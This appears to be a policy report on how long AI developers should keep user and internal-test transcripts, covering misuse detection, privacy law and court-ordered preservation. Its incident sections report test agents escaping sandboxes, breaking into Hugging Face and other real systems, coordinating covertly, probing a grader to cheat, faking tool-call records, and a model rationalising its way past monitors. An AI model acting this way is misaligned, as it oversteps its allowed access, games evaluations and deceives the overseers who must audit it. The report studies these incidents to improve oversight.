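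The checklist was also harder to overwhelm with repeated messages. When an attacker repeated the messages from one conversation 25 times, copies filled the selected messages and that monitor's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Results at lower levels of repetition were uneven, and at 15 copies the monitor using selected messages did better than Magnet. A general advantage for the checklist is still plausible, because ticking the same item again changes nothing.

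Magnet can find only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components. If the developer learns of a new kind of attack in April, it cannot tell from March's checklists who obtained the new components. If it had kept the text, it could run the language model again with those components added to the list. Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm, and assumed that each attacker used one account and did not adapt to the monitor.

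A user's ticks on the checklist also never expire, which helps against slow campaigns but could be a problem for long-standing customers. Over several years, the bank's programmers might innocently produce a login page, an email template and code that sends messages. If they all share one account, Magnet could eventually flag the bank for work that nobody intended to combine. A developer could make old ticks expire, but then it would have to choose a retention window for the checklist too.

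Classifier scores are even smaller than checklists, but they work badly for split tasks. In Brown and colleagues' 2025 tests, an off-the-shelf safety classifier scored 0.60 on individual parts of split tasks, where guessing would score 0.5. A sum of months of these scores would be mostly noise. Scores are more useful for detecting repeated attempts at a forbidden request, since many of those attempts look suspicious on their own.

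A developer could keep the text for 30 days and a checklist completed by software for longer. If the checklist triggered an alert, a reviewer could use recent transcripts to confirm part of the evidence. In a six-month campaign, however, the text behind the earliest checklist entries would have been deleted, so the reviewer would have to decide whether to act against a customer based on software judgements that nobody could check.

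## What have stored records revealed after the fact?

Stored records have exposed break-ins by AI agents that the developer had missed, in one case for at least six months. The table covers five cases from 2025 and 2026. It is clear in only one of them, the attack on Hugging Face, that a 30-day retention period would have preserved the main evidence.

The last three columns show whether the evidence would have survived under retention windows of 0, 30 and 90 days, assuming the developer made no exception for flagged content.

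| Case | Date of event | Date of discovery | Delay | 0 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Still running in September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Unclear | No | Last 30 days only | Last 90 days only |
| Tumbler Ridge attacker's first ChatGPT account | Banned in June 2025 | Relevant again on 10 February 2026 | 225–254 days | No | No | No |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 7–9 days | No | Yes | Yes |
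| Earliest of three incidents Anthropic found in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 85–114 days | No | No | Only from about 25 April |
| Fourth incident, found later | January 2026 | August 2026 | At least 182 days | No | No | No |

The first two cases involve misuse by users. In the other three, the developer's own agents broke into real systems during tests. The developer wrote the prompts for those tests itself, so customers' retention terms do not apply and it can usually keep the transcripts as long as it wants.

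### Users' accounts, before and after a ban

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and, after investigating, concluded that it was an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, according to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the full report, Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates real cases of misuse, identified and disrupted the campaign.

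If Anthropic had stored nothing, its investigators could have read only the requests that arrived after they began looking. With 30-day retention, they could also have read those from the previous month. Anthropic published its findings on 13 November, about two months after it noticed the activity. Under a 30-day rule, the September transcripts would have been deleted by then unless investigators had exempted them. Anthropic later cited state-sponsored espionage as a reason for its 30-day rule, but without a start date for this campaign, the case doesn't show whether 30 days is long enough.

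OpenAI had a record of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT activity before the attack but did not alert the police in time. On 10 February 2026, the attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, DW reported. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had considered referring it to the police. They decided against it because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral.

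After the attack, OpenAI gave the police information about the person's use of ChatGPT, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. OpenAI therefore still had some record of the account more than seven months after the ban. If it had deleted everything 90 days after the ban, it would have had nothing by the end of September. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its newer criteria. That would be hard to judge without the conversations or detailed notes about them, but her letter does not say which OpenAI kept, or how long it keeps records of banned accounts.

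The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising people who return after a ban did not detect. O’Leary says the company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public. Even a developer that keeps identifying details from a banned account may fail to recognise a returning user who gives a different name or uses a different device.

### The attack on Hugging Face

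OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, a week after the attack ended. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and the agents were not supposed to have internet access.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI then learned that its own agents were involved, according to its technical report on the incident. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity connected to Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the agents. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those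 credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation, so records from both companies supported the connection.

The alert on 19 July came from a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that intrusion, OpenAI might not have known until Hugging Face traced the server name. A seven-day window would have deleted most of the evidence by 20 July. A 30-day window would have kept the attack itself but lost some of the earlier activity:

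| Date in 2026 | Event in OpenAI's records | Age on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first known file to Artifactory | 91 days |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message asking other agents for help | 69 days |
| 26 May | Agents use Artifactory to reach the internet | 55 days |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory | 24 days |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again from a rebuilt Artifactory | 12 days |
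| 11 July | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems | 9 days |

Even a 90-day retention period would have been a day too short to cover the first file. The older records help explain why the attack happened. OpenAI trained the main model involved in the attack while agents could exchange messages through Artifactory and use it to reach the internet. When the company reviewed millions of past runs, it found that agents had sometimes learned to communicate through shared systems during training, and that training had reinforced this behavior.

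In one OpenAI training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. If OpenAI had kept only a count of these messages, it would have missed this increase.

OpenAI might have lost some early evidence, including much of the original message board, if responders had wiped the old Artifactory server. Artifactory stopped working on 4 July after heavy use by the agents. The next day, responders took it offline and preserved its storage, then built a replacement.

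OpenAI already had enough information to intervene before the attack, so a longer retention window would not have corrected its decisions. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents exchanging messages through Artifactory, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the server failed in July, responders found that someone had gained administrator access, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

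The transcripts also gave outside investigators a clearer idea of why the agents attacked. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

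Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 are 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed on the message board.

Reading these records cost far more than storing them. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged five million tokens each, the text would take up about 26 gigabytes and cost about 50 cents a month to store at the cloud prices used earlier. Over six days, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI, partly because they needed AI agents to do most of the reading. METR says these agents made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

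### Anthropic's old test runs

Anthropic found break-ins by its own models when it searched transcripts it had stored. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began a review that covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest to April. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

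Anthropic could not rely on the victims to report the incidents. It initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is probably too strong, since Anthropic might have found them later for another reason, but it started looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

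The timing of OpenAI's announcement therefore affected how far back Anthropic's records had to go. On 24 July, a 90-day window would have reached back to about 25 April and might have included the earliest incidents. If OpenAI had announced this a month later, Anthropic would have needed more than 90 days of records to find anything from April.

Anthropic's first search missed an incident even though the transcripts were available. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR to study, staff discovered a set that the search had overlooked. The set included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. This search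 found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Storing all 481 million transcripts would cost only about $3,900 a month if they averaged 100,000 tokens. The delays in these cases are good evidence for keeping internal test logs for at least a year, but weaker evidence about how long to keep customers' conversations, where the harm to privacy is much greater.

Internal logs can still contain other people's private information. In one incident, Claude extracted credentials from a company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Any data Claude displayed would be in the transcript, so the developer should restrict who can read that transcript.

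Anthropic also revised its explanation because of the stored text. In July, it said Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend). It later restarted the models from points partway through the transcripts, with some of the evidence changed. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behavior, although the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing.

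Anthropic also examined the models' activations, presumably by running the stored transcripts through the models again. Both experiments required the full text.

### Gaps in the logs

Records of an agent's work are less reliable when the agent can interfere with them. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which agents had made a tool call appear to do something other than what it did. These cases were small, obvious tests of the technique. The investigators could not rule out subtler changes designed to be harder to detect.

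This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both could be true if OpenAI means that agents never changed a log entry after the system wrote it, since a log can accurately record output that an agent had already falsified. OpenAI has not published enough detail to settle this.

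Most of METR's transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's work, partly because the agents' software environments sometimes reset and erased recent history. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July. Agents also exchanged some information elsewhere, including on outside services.

The transcripts did not include the time of each action. The investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. The approximate times were enough to establish the order of the main events, but an investigator could easily get the order wrong when hundreds of agents were acting within minutes of each other.

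By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages in any important way but could not rule it out. A developer could reduce this risk by immediately copying each new message to a system the agents cannot reach.

Network logs provide another check because they record connections separately from the agent's account of its work. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In Anthropic's tests, a fairly simple alert for unexpected internet connections might have revealed the problem months earlier.

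### How much internal activity do developers review?

Before the summer of 2026, both companies had important gaps in their review of internal agents. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning, but mainly when staff used coding agents. The attack on Hugging Face began in research tests, where OpenAI did less of this monitoring.

Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time. For most others, software reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs in total. A random 1% sample of all runs would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven, and a 10% sample would have had about a 52% chance. Anthropic does not say how large its sample was.

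OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning in every workload where a model can use tools. It has extended the monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models and to staff use of coding agents. The monitors check reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions for signs of problems such as deception, data theft or attempts to get around security. OpenAI does not say in its report how much of its research activity these monitors covered by August.

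OpenAI also aims to notify people within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most serious alerts go to staff on call at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a pause could come about an hour after the monitor's finding.

Responders were slower on 19 July, when they began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the first alert. In the meantime, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a storage service. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. The 27 June alert also shows that people may see a warning and still let the agents continue.

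Anthropic's new classifier monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has deployed a similar classifier in higher-risk training, with changes intended to avoid teaching models to evade it. It has also expanded after-the-fact review to cover "most other forms" of internal use of its most capable agents, which leaves some internal use unmonitored.

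Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to continuously monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network traffic. This may matter as much as Anthropic's internal monitoring, because the same partner built the tests involved in all four incidents.

When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one. It missed that one because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic is trying to make this monitor harder to mislead and can test each new version on the stored transcript.

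Human reviewers make similar mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

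## What must be kept by law, and what must be deleted?

No general law in Europe or the United States fixes how many days a developer must keep ordinary prompts and answers. European privacy law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, but lets them choose how long to keep it if they can justify the choice. Most laws that set a minimum retention period cover narrower records, such as the logs of an AI system that assesses loan applications. A developer can probably justify keeping all its European customers' text for 30 days, but it would struggle to justify two years.

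### The duty to delete

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. Most of the bank's prompts will contain some, even if only a customer's name in a contract. Under Article 5, a company may collect personal data only for a specific purpose (purpose limitation) and may use no more than that purpose requires (data minimisation). Once the purpose no longer requires the data, the company must delete it or make it anonymous (storage limitation).

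"Safety" is probably too vague a purpose for keeping transcripts. Barberá's *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) examined language models for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, although the views are her own. She warned against purposes as broad as "developing and improving an AI system", according to PPC Land's *Navigating the hidden risks of LLMs in modern marketing*. A developer would do better to name the misuse it is looking for and explain why it needs old transcripts to find it.

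The "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data, must justify storing it. For a ChatGPT subscriber, that is OpenAI. For the bank's assistant, it is normally the bank, with Anthropic as its processor. But a processor that uses data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, and Anthropic seems to do this when it searches every customer's traffic for misuse. The bank and Anthropic may therefore both need a legal justification for the same 30 days of storage.

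Removing names may not end these duties. In July 2026, the EDPB published draft guidelines under which the same data can be personal for one company and anonymous for another that cannot identify anyone in it. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) explains that a processor has to treat the data as its customer would. If Anthropic strips the names from the bank's transcripts but the bank can still tell who wrote them, the text remains personal data while Anthropic handles it for the bank. The same probably applies to classifier scores stored under a user number. The EDPB was taking comments until 30 October 2026, so this rule may change.

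### Justifying 30 days

The GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data, and most of them suit safety monitoring badly. Consent is impractical because an attacker would refuse it and nobody has asked the people named in the bank's documents. A developer can rely on a legal obligation only where EU or national law requires the monitoring. That leaves "legitimate interest", which a company can use if its need for the data outweighs the effect on the people concerned.

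Regulators have accepted legitimate interest as a basis for similar work. The EDPB's opinion on AI models (2024) lists improving threat detection in an information system as an interest that may qualify. The EDPB (2026) reported that companies and other respondents welcomed its view that online services may use legitimate interest for voluntary searches for illegal content. That guidance concerns services covered by the EU's Digital Services Act, so it supports an AI developer's case only by analogy.

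Suppose a developer handles a million conversations a day with European users and wants to keep the text for 30 days to find tasks that attackers have split across conversations. The EDPB's opinion sets out three steps.

The developer first has to show that its interest is lawful, clearly stated and "real and present, not speculative". The espionage campaign that Anthropic found in 2025 would help show that the interest is real, as would any cases the developer has found itself.

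The developer then has to show that storage is necessary. It could use the earlier calculation that reviewing 30 days of records is far more likely to reveal a slow campaign than reviewing seven. It also has to explain why a checklist like Magnet's could not replace the text. Its best answer is that a checklist covers only known methods of attack.

That answer depends on how good the less intrusive alternative has to be. The EDPB asks whether an alternative would achieve the purpose "just as effectively", and a checklist would not. But a footnote in the same opinion quotes an adviser to the EU's top court, who argued in a 2008 case about immigration records that an alternative only had to "perform adequately". A regulator who took that view could point out that Magnet caught slightly more attacks in testing than a monitor that used stored messages. The developer's case for 30 days would then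 be much weaker.

In the last step, the developer weighs its interest against its users' rights. The EDPB warns that indiscriminate data collection to build AI models can make people feel watched and censor themselves. Stored conversations could plausibly have the same effect. The developer can reduce this risk by deleting text automatically, letting few people read it, logging each access and telling users about all of this in advance.

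### Why two years is harder

To defend a longer retention window, the developer would need to know how old its evidence usually is when investigators use it. Suppose investigators confirm 200 serious cases in a year, and the records they needed were less than 30 days old in 170 cases, between 30 and 90 days old in 24, and older in six.

| What the developer keeps | Conversations in storage | Cases it could have found |
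|---|---|---|
| Everything for 30 days | 30 million | 170 |
| Everything for 90 days | 90 million | 194 |
| Everything for two years | 730 million | 200 |
| Everything for 30 days, and the flagged 0.1% for two years | 30.7 million | 170 to 200 |

Extending the window from 90 days to two years would store eight times as much text and find six more cases. Those six might matter a great deal if one involved a biological weapon, so the number of cases is not enough to decide whether to extend the window. But a regulator would ask whether the developer needed to keep everyone's text to find them.

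Keeping only flagged conversations for two years, as Anthropic may do, is easier to defend, but most flags may be wrong. If 98% are false alarms, as in the earlier example, the developer would hold about 715,000 innocent conversations after two years. The developer could defend the policy better if it checked flags promptly and returned false alarms to the 30-day schedule.

The GDPR also lets organisations keep personal data longer for scientific research, with safeguards. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) lists six factors the EDPB uses to decide what counts as research, including a proper method, independent researchers and results that others can check. A published study of how attackers change their methods might qualify, but routine monitoring of customers' accounts almost certainly would not.

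The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, chose not to let its cloud suppliers store any text. Its staff use GPT@EC, a chatbot service that the European Commission runs. According to its privacy notice (EDPS, 2026), the service runs with the cloud provider's abuse monitoring switched off. The Commission's own software scans each prompt and answer as it passes and stores nothing for that purpose.

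However, the notice also lists encrypted prompts, answers and scan results among the data collected for audits, and sets a one-year retention period for audit logs. So the text seems to be kept for a year, in a form that even administrators cannot read. Login records are kept for six months and billing records for two years. The arrangement is a weak precedent for a service open to the public, because its users are civil servants whom their employer can identify, and few are likely to be planning an attack.

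### Erasure requests and sensitive subjects

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their data, and the company normally has a month to respond. A developer that deletes text after 30 days will often have done so before that deadline, although the GDPR also requires erasure "without undue delay". A developer that keeps text for two years has to find the records of each person who asks and decide whether it has grounds to refuse.

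A developer will sometimes have to delete monitoring data when a user asks. A company that relies on legitimate interest must stop using a person's data when that person objects, unless it has compelling reasons that override the objection or needs the data for a legal claim. An attacker who asks a developer to erase evidence can therefore expect a refusal, but a biology teacher who was flagged by mistake and then cleared has a good claim to deletion.

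Deletion also has to include back-up copies. When European regulators examined how organisations handled erasure requests, they found that many had trouble setting retention periods and deleting data from back-ups, according to an EDPB announcement republished by Europrivacy. Some used weak anonymisation methods instead of deleting the data.

A developer's case is probably weakest for sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include information about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. People discuss all of these with chatbots. To use such data, a company needs more than a legitimate interest. It must also meet one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's top court held that if a company collects sensitive and other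 data together without separating them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the restriction.

A developer could filter out sensitive passages before storage, but the filter would make mistakes and might remove evidence. A subscriber could give explicit consent for their own data, but not for a colleague whose illness they mention.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets more companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, under strict conditions. A developer cannot use that exception to look for hackers. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. The EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* (2026) records that the EDPB and EDPS gave their views on it in February 2026.

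### Logs of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act requires some businesses to keep logs from "high-risk" AI systems for at least six months. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The bank's contract assistant would not normally count as high-risk, but a system that decides which customers can borrow would.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs under their own control.

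The 2026 amendment postponed all three. For most of these systems, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

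Article 12 doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain. They must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists required entries only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically include inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that this is too little, because many failures come from how people delegate work to the system and supervise it. For the bank, that could mean also recording whether a loan officer examined a recommendation before accepting it.

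If the bank builds its lending system on Claude, these duties fall mainly on the bank, because it is both provider and deployer and Anthropic supplies only the underlying model. Anthropic's transcripts, kept for 30 days, would not last long enough to meet these duties, and the bank might not be able to retrieve them. A bank that has a zero-data-retention agreement with Anthropic would still have to keep its own logs. As a financial institution, it must keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires.

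### Incidents and documents

Laws aimed at frontier developers mostly require plans, reports and audits. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for outside audits. None of the three appears to set a retention period for usage logs. SB 53's five-year retention period applies to the unredacted text of safety documents that a developer publishes with redactions.

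These deadlines start once a developer knows about an incident, so a developer that stores little may have less to report. OpenAI plans to gather material for a report from its investigation only after it decides that the law requires the report. The report's quality will therefore depend on which records are left by then.

European rules go further for incidents that a developer does find. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI uses to show that it complies, sets deadlines of between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Developers that sign the safety chapter also agree to keep, for at least five years, the information they gather about a serious incident. That would probably include any transcripts the investigators relied on, but not the rest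 of that month's traffic. The Code's ten-year retention period for model documentation does not cover customers' conversations either.

### Abuse material and network logs

American law requires a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and preserve the contents of the report for a year. The preservation period was 90 days until Congress extended it in 2024. The law does not require companies to search for the material, so it applies only to what they find or others report to them.

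From 2 December 2026, the EU prohibits companies from offering AI systems that foreseeably produce such material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. Under the amending regulation, abuse detection is one possible safeguard, and providers should correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The regulation sets no retention period for this work, and any tracking of misuse must comply with privacy law.

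China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that operate networks to keep logs of network operations and security events for at least six months. These logs do not obviously include the text of every conversation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit providers from unlawfully keeping prompts and usage records that identify a user. But if a provider finds someone using the service for illegal activity, it must keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities.

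### Where the records may go

The GDPR does not require companies to store data in Europe. They can transfer it abroad if it keeps adequate legal protection, for instance through standard contract terms. It also counts as a transfer when a separate company reads a file from another country. If a reviewer at Anthropic's American company opens a German bank's transcript, the bank needs that protection even if the file never leaves a server in Frankfurt.

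Some customers need their requests processed in their own country, as well as their data stored there. According to Mint (2026), some Indian businesses had delayed important uses of AI for this reason before OpenAI announced on 12 November 2026 that it could also process requests in India. The service covers one model, GPT-6 Luna, through two of OpenAI's APIs. OpenAI has also added Australia and Japan. A safety team looking for one attacker with accounts in several of these countries may have to search each country's records separately.

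Professional secrecy can restrict access even within one country. Swiss law makes it a crime for bank staff and their contractors to reveal client information, and EU financial rules require a bank's technology contracts to state where suppliers will store and process data. A developer that signs a business associate agreement with an American hospital must return or destroy patient records when the contract ends, if feasible. Lawyers' communications with clients can lose their legal protection if outsiders see them, so a law firm may object to human review more than to storage.

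### Who has to do what

The table shows which companies each rule binds and where it can conflict with another duty or promise.

| Rule | Model developer | Deploying business | Cloud provider | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR limits on storage | Yes, especially for its own monitoring | Yes, usually as controller | Yes, usually as processor | Every minimum period below |
| AI Act logs, at least six months | Only if it also provides the high-risk system | Yes, for logs it controls | Not normally | GDPR; zero data retention |
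| EU Code incident files, at least five years | Yes, if it signed | No | No | GDPR erasure requests |
| US preservation of reported abuse material, one year | Yes | If it runs an online service | Yes | GDPR; zero data retention |
| Chinese network logs, at least six months | If it operates a network in China | If it operates a network in China | If it operates a network in China | Short retention windows |
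| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Yes, above certain sizes | No | No | Little, since they set no period for usage logs |
| Secrecy and location rules | Mostly through contracts | Yes | Mostly through contracts | Central safety review |

The AI Act addresses the first conflict by applying its six-month minimum unless other law, "in particular" EU privacy law, provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* calls the minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but the bank would still have to limit what each log contains. It could keep times, model versions, scores and decisions for six months and delete most of the conversation text sooner, if the remaining log still shows how the system reached a decision. Official guidance on how to apply the two laws together was still being drafted in June 2026, when IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026)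 reported that regulators might adopt a final version by the end of the year.

Foreign laws are harder to reconcile with the GDPR. The GDPR recognises a "legal obligation" only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an American or Chinese duty to keep records does not count. A developer that preserves a European user's file for a year because American law requires it therefore needs another legal basis, probably legitimate interest. That basis should be easy to defend for reported abuse material, where the file is specific and the harm is severe, but it would be much harder to defend for six months of logs on every user.

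## Who else can obtain the records once they exist?

A developer that stores conversations to look for misuse cannot guarantee that they will be used only for that purpose. Courts can order the developer to hand them over, police can demand them, thieves can copy them, and contractors may read them. So far, publishers suing OpenAI have obtained far more conversations than the police have.

### The order to stop deleting

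The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles. The Times and other publishers wanted users' conversations, including ones OpenAI was about to delete, as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced news stories. OpenAI objected in January 2025 that preserving them would be disproportionate and conflict with its retention policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the conversations on 13 May 2025. She then refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein refused to overrule her.

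The order made OpenAI indefinitely keep API logs and ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, which it normally erases within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without ZDR. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Wang confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that Enterprise was exempt. OpenAI does not explain why.

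Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were exempt because OpenAI had stored none of their data. But OpenAI would have had to keep the prompts of a bank on ordinary API terms, even though the bank had no part in the lawsuit.

ZDR may not protect a customer from every court order. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to start keeping visitor data that passed through its servers' memory, although the site had chosen not to log it. A plaintiff could argue that an AI developer should have to keep prompts for the same reason. The court would have to weigh the burden on the developer and its customers, which would be much heavier than in TorrentSpy's case.

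OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still requires OpenAI to hold the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving outputs from accounts linked to 89 listed web domains, many of which appear to be small news sites.

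OpenAI says the data it still holds dates from April to September 2025. The period probably starts in April because conversations that users deleted in the middle of that month were still awaiting erasure when the order arrived. Some of those conversations may still exist about a year and a half after users deleted them. Only "a small, audited OpenAI legal and security team" can access the retained data, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI therefore cannot search it for misuse, so the longer storage reduces users' privacy without making them safer.

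The order was in force for 136 days. At constant traffic, an API log designed to hold 30 days of records would have grown to 166 days, about five and a half times its intended size.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted conversations that nobody had deleted. They first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The dispute then moved to a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes, so the sample was at most about a thousandth of the total.

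The sample left out business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill says the sample also left out temporary and deleted chats. Deletion therefore protected some users from this demand, though it had not protected others from the preservation order.

OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang rejected the offer, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, finding that she had given privacy enough weight, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). OpenAI complied after removing or masking identifying details, and it restricts what the publishers can copy and print. These measures reduce the risk to users, but a person who describes an unusual job and a rare illness may be recognisable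 without a name.

Wang had also pointed out that Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in another case. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's decision set no precedent. That is legally correct, but when one developer cooperates, it is harder for the next to argue that a similar demand is unreasonable.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The two orders together cover 108 million records.

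In a motion filed on 9 July, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of hiding its ability to search its logs for their articles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). Crane-Newman reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* that they also accused it of destroying millions of chat histories. The motion relies on an OpenAI employee's testimony, but what he admitted is blacked out in the public version, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is.

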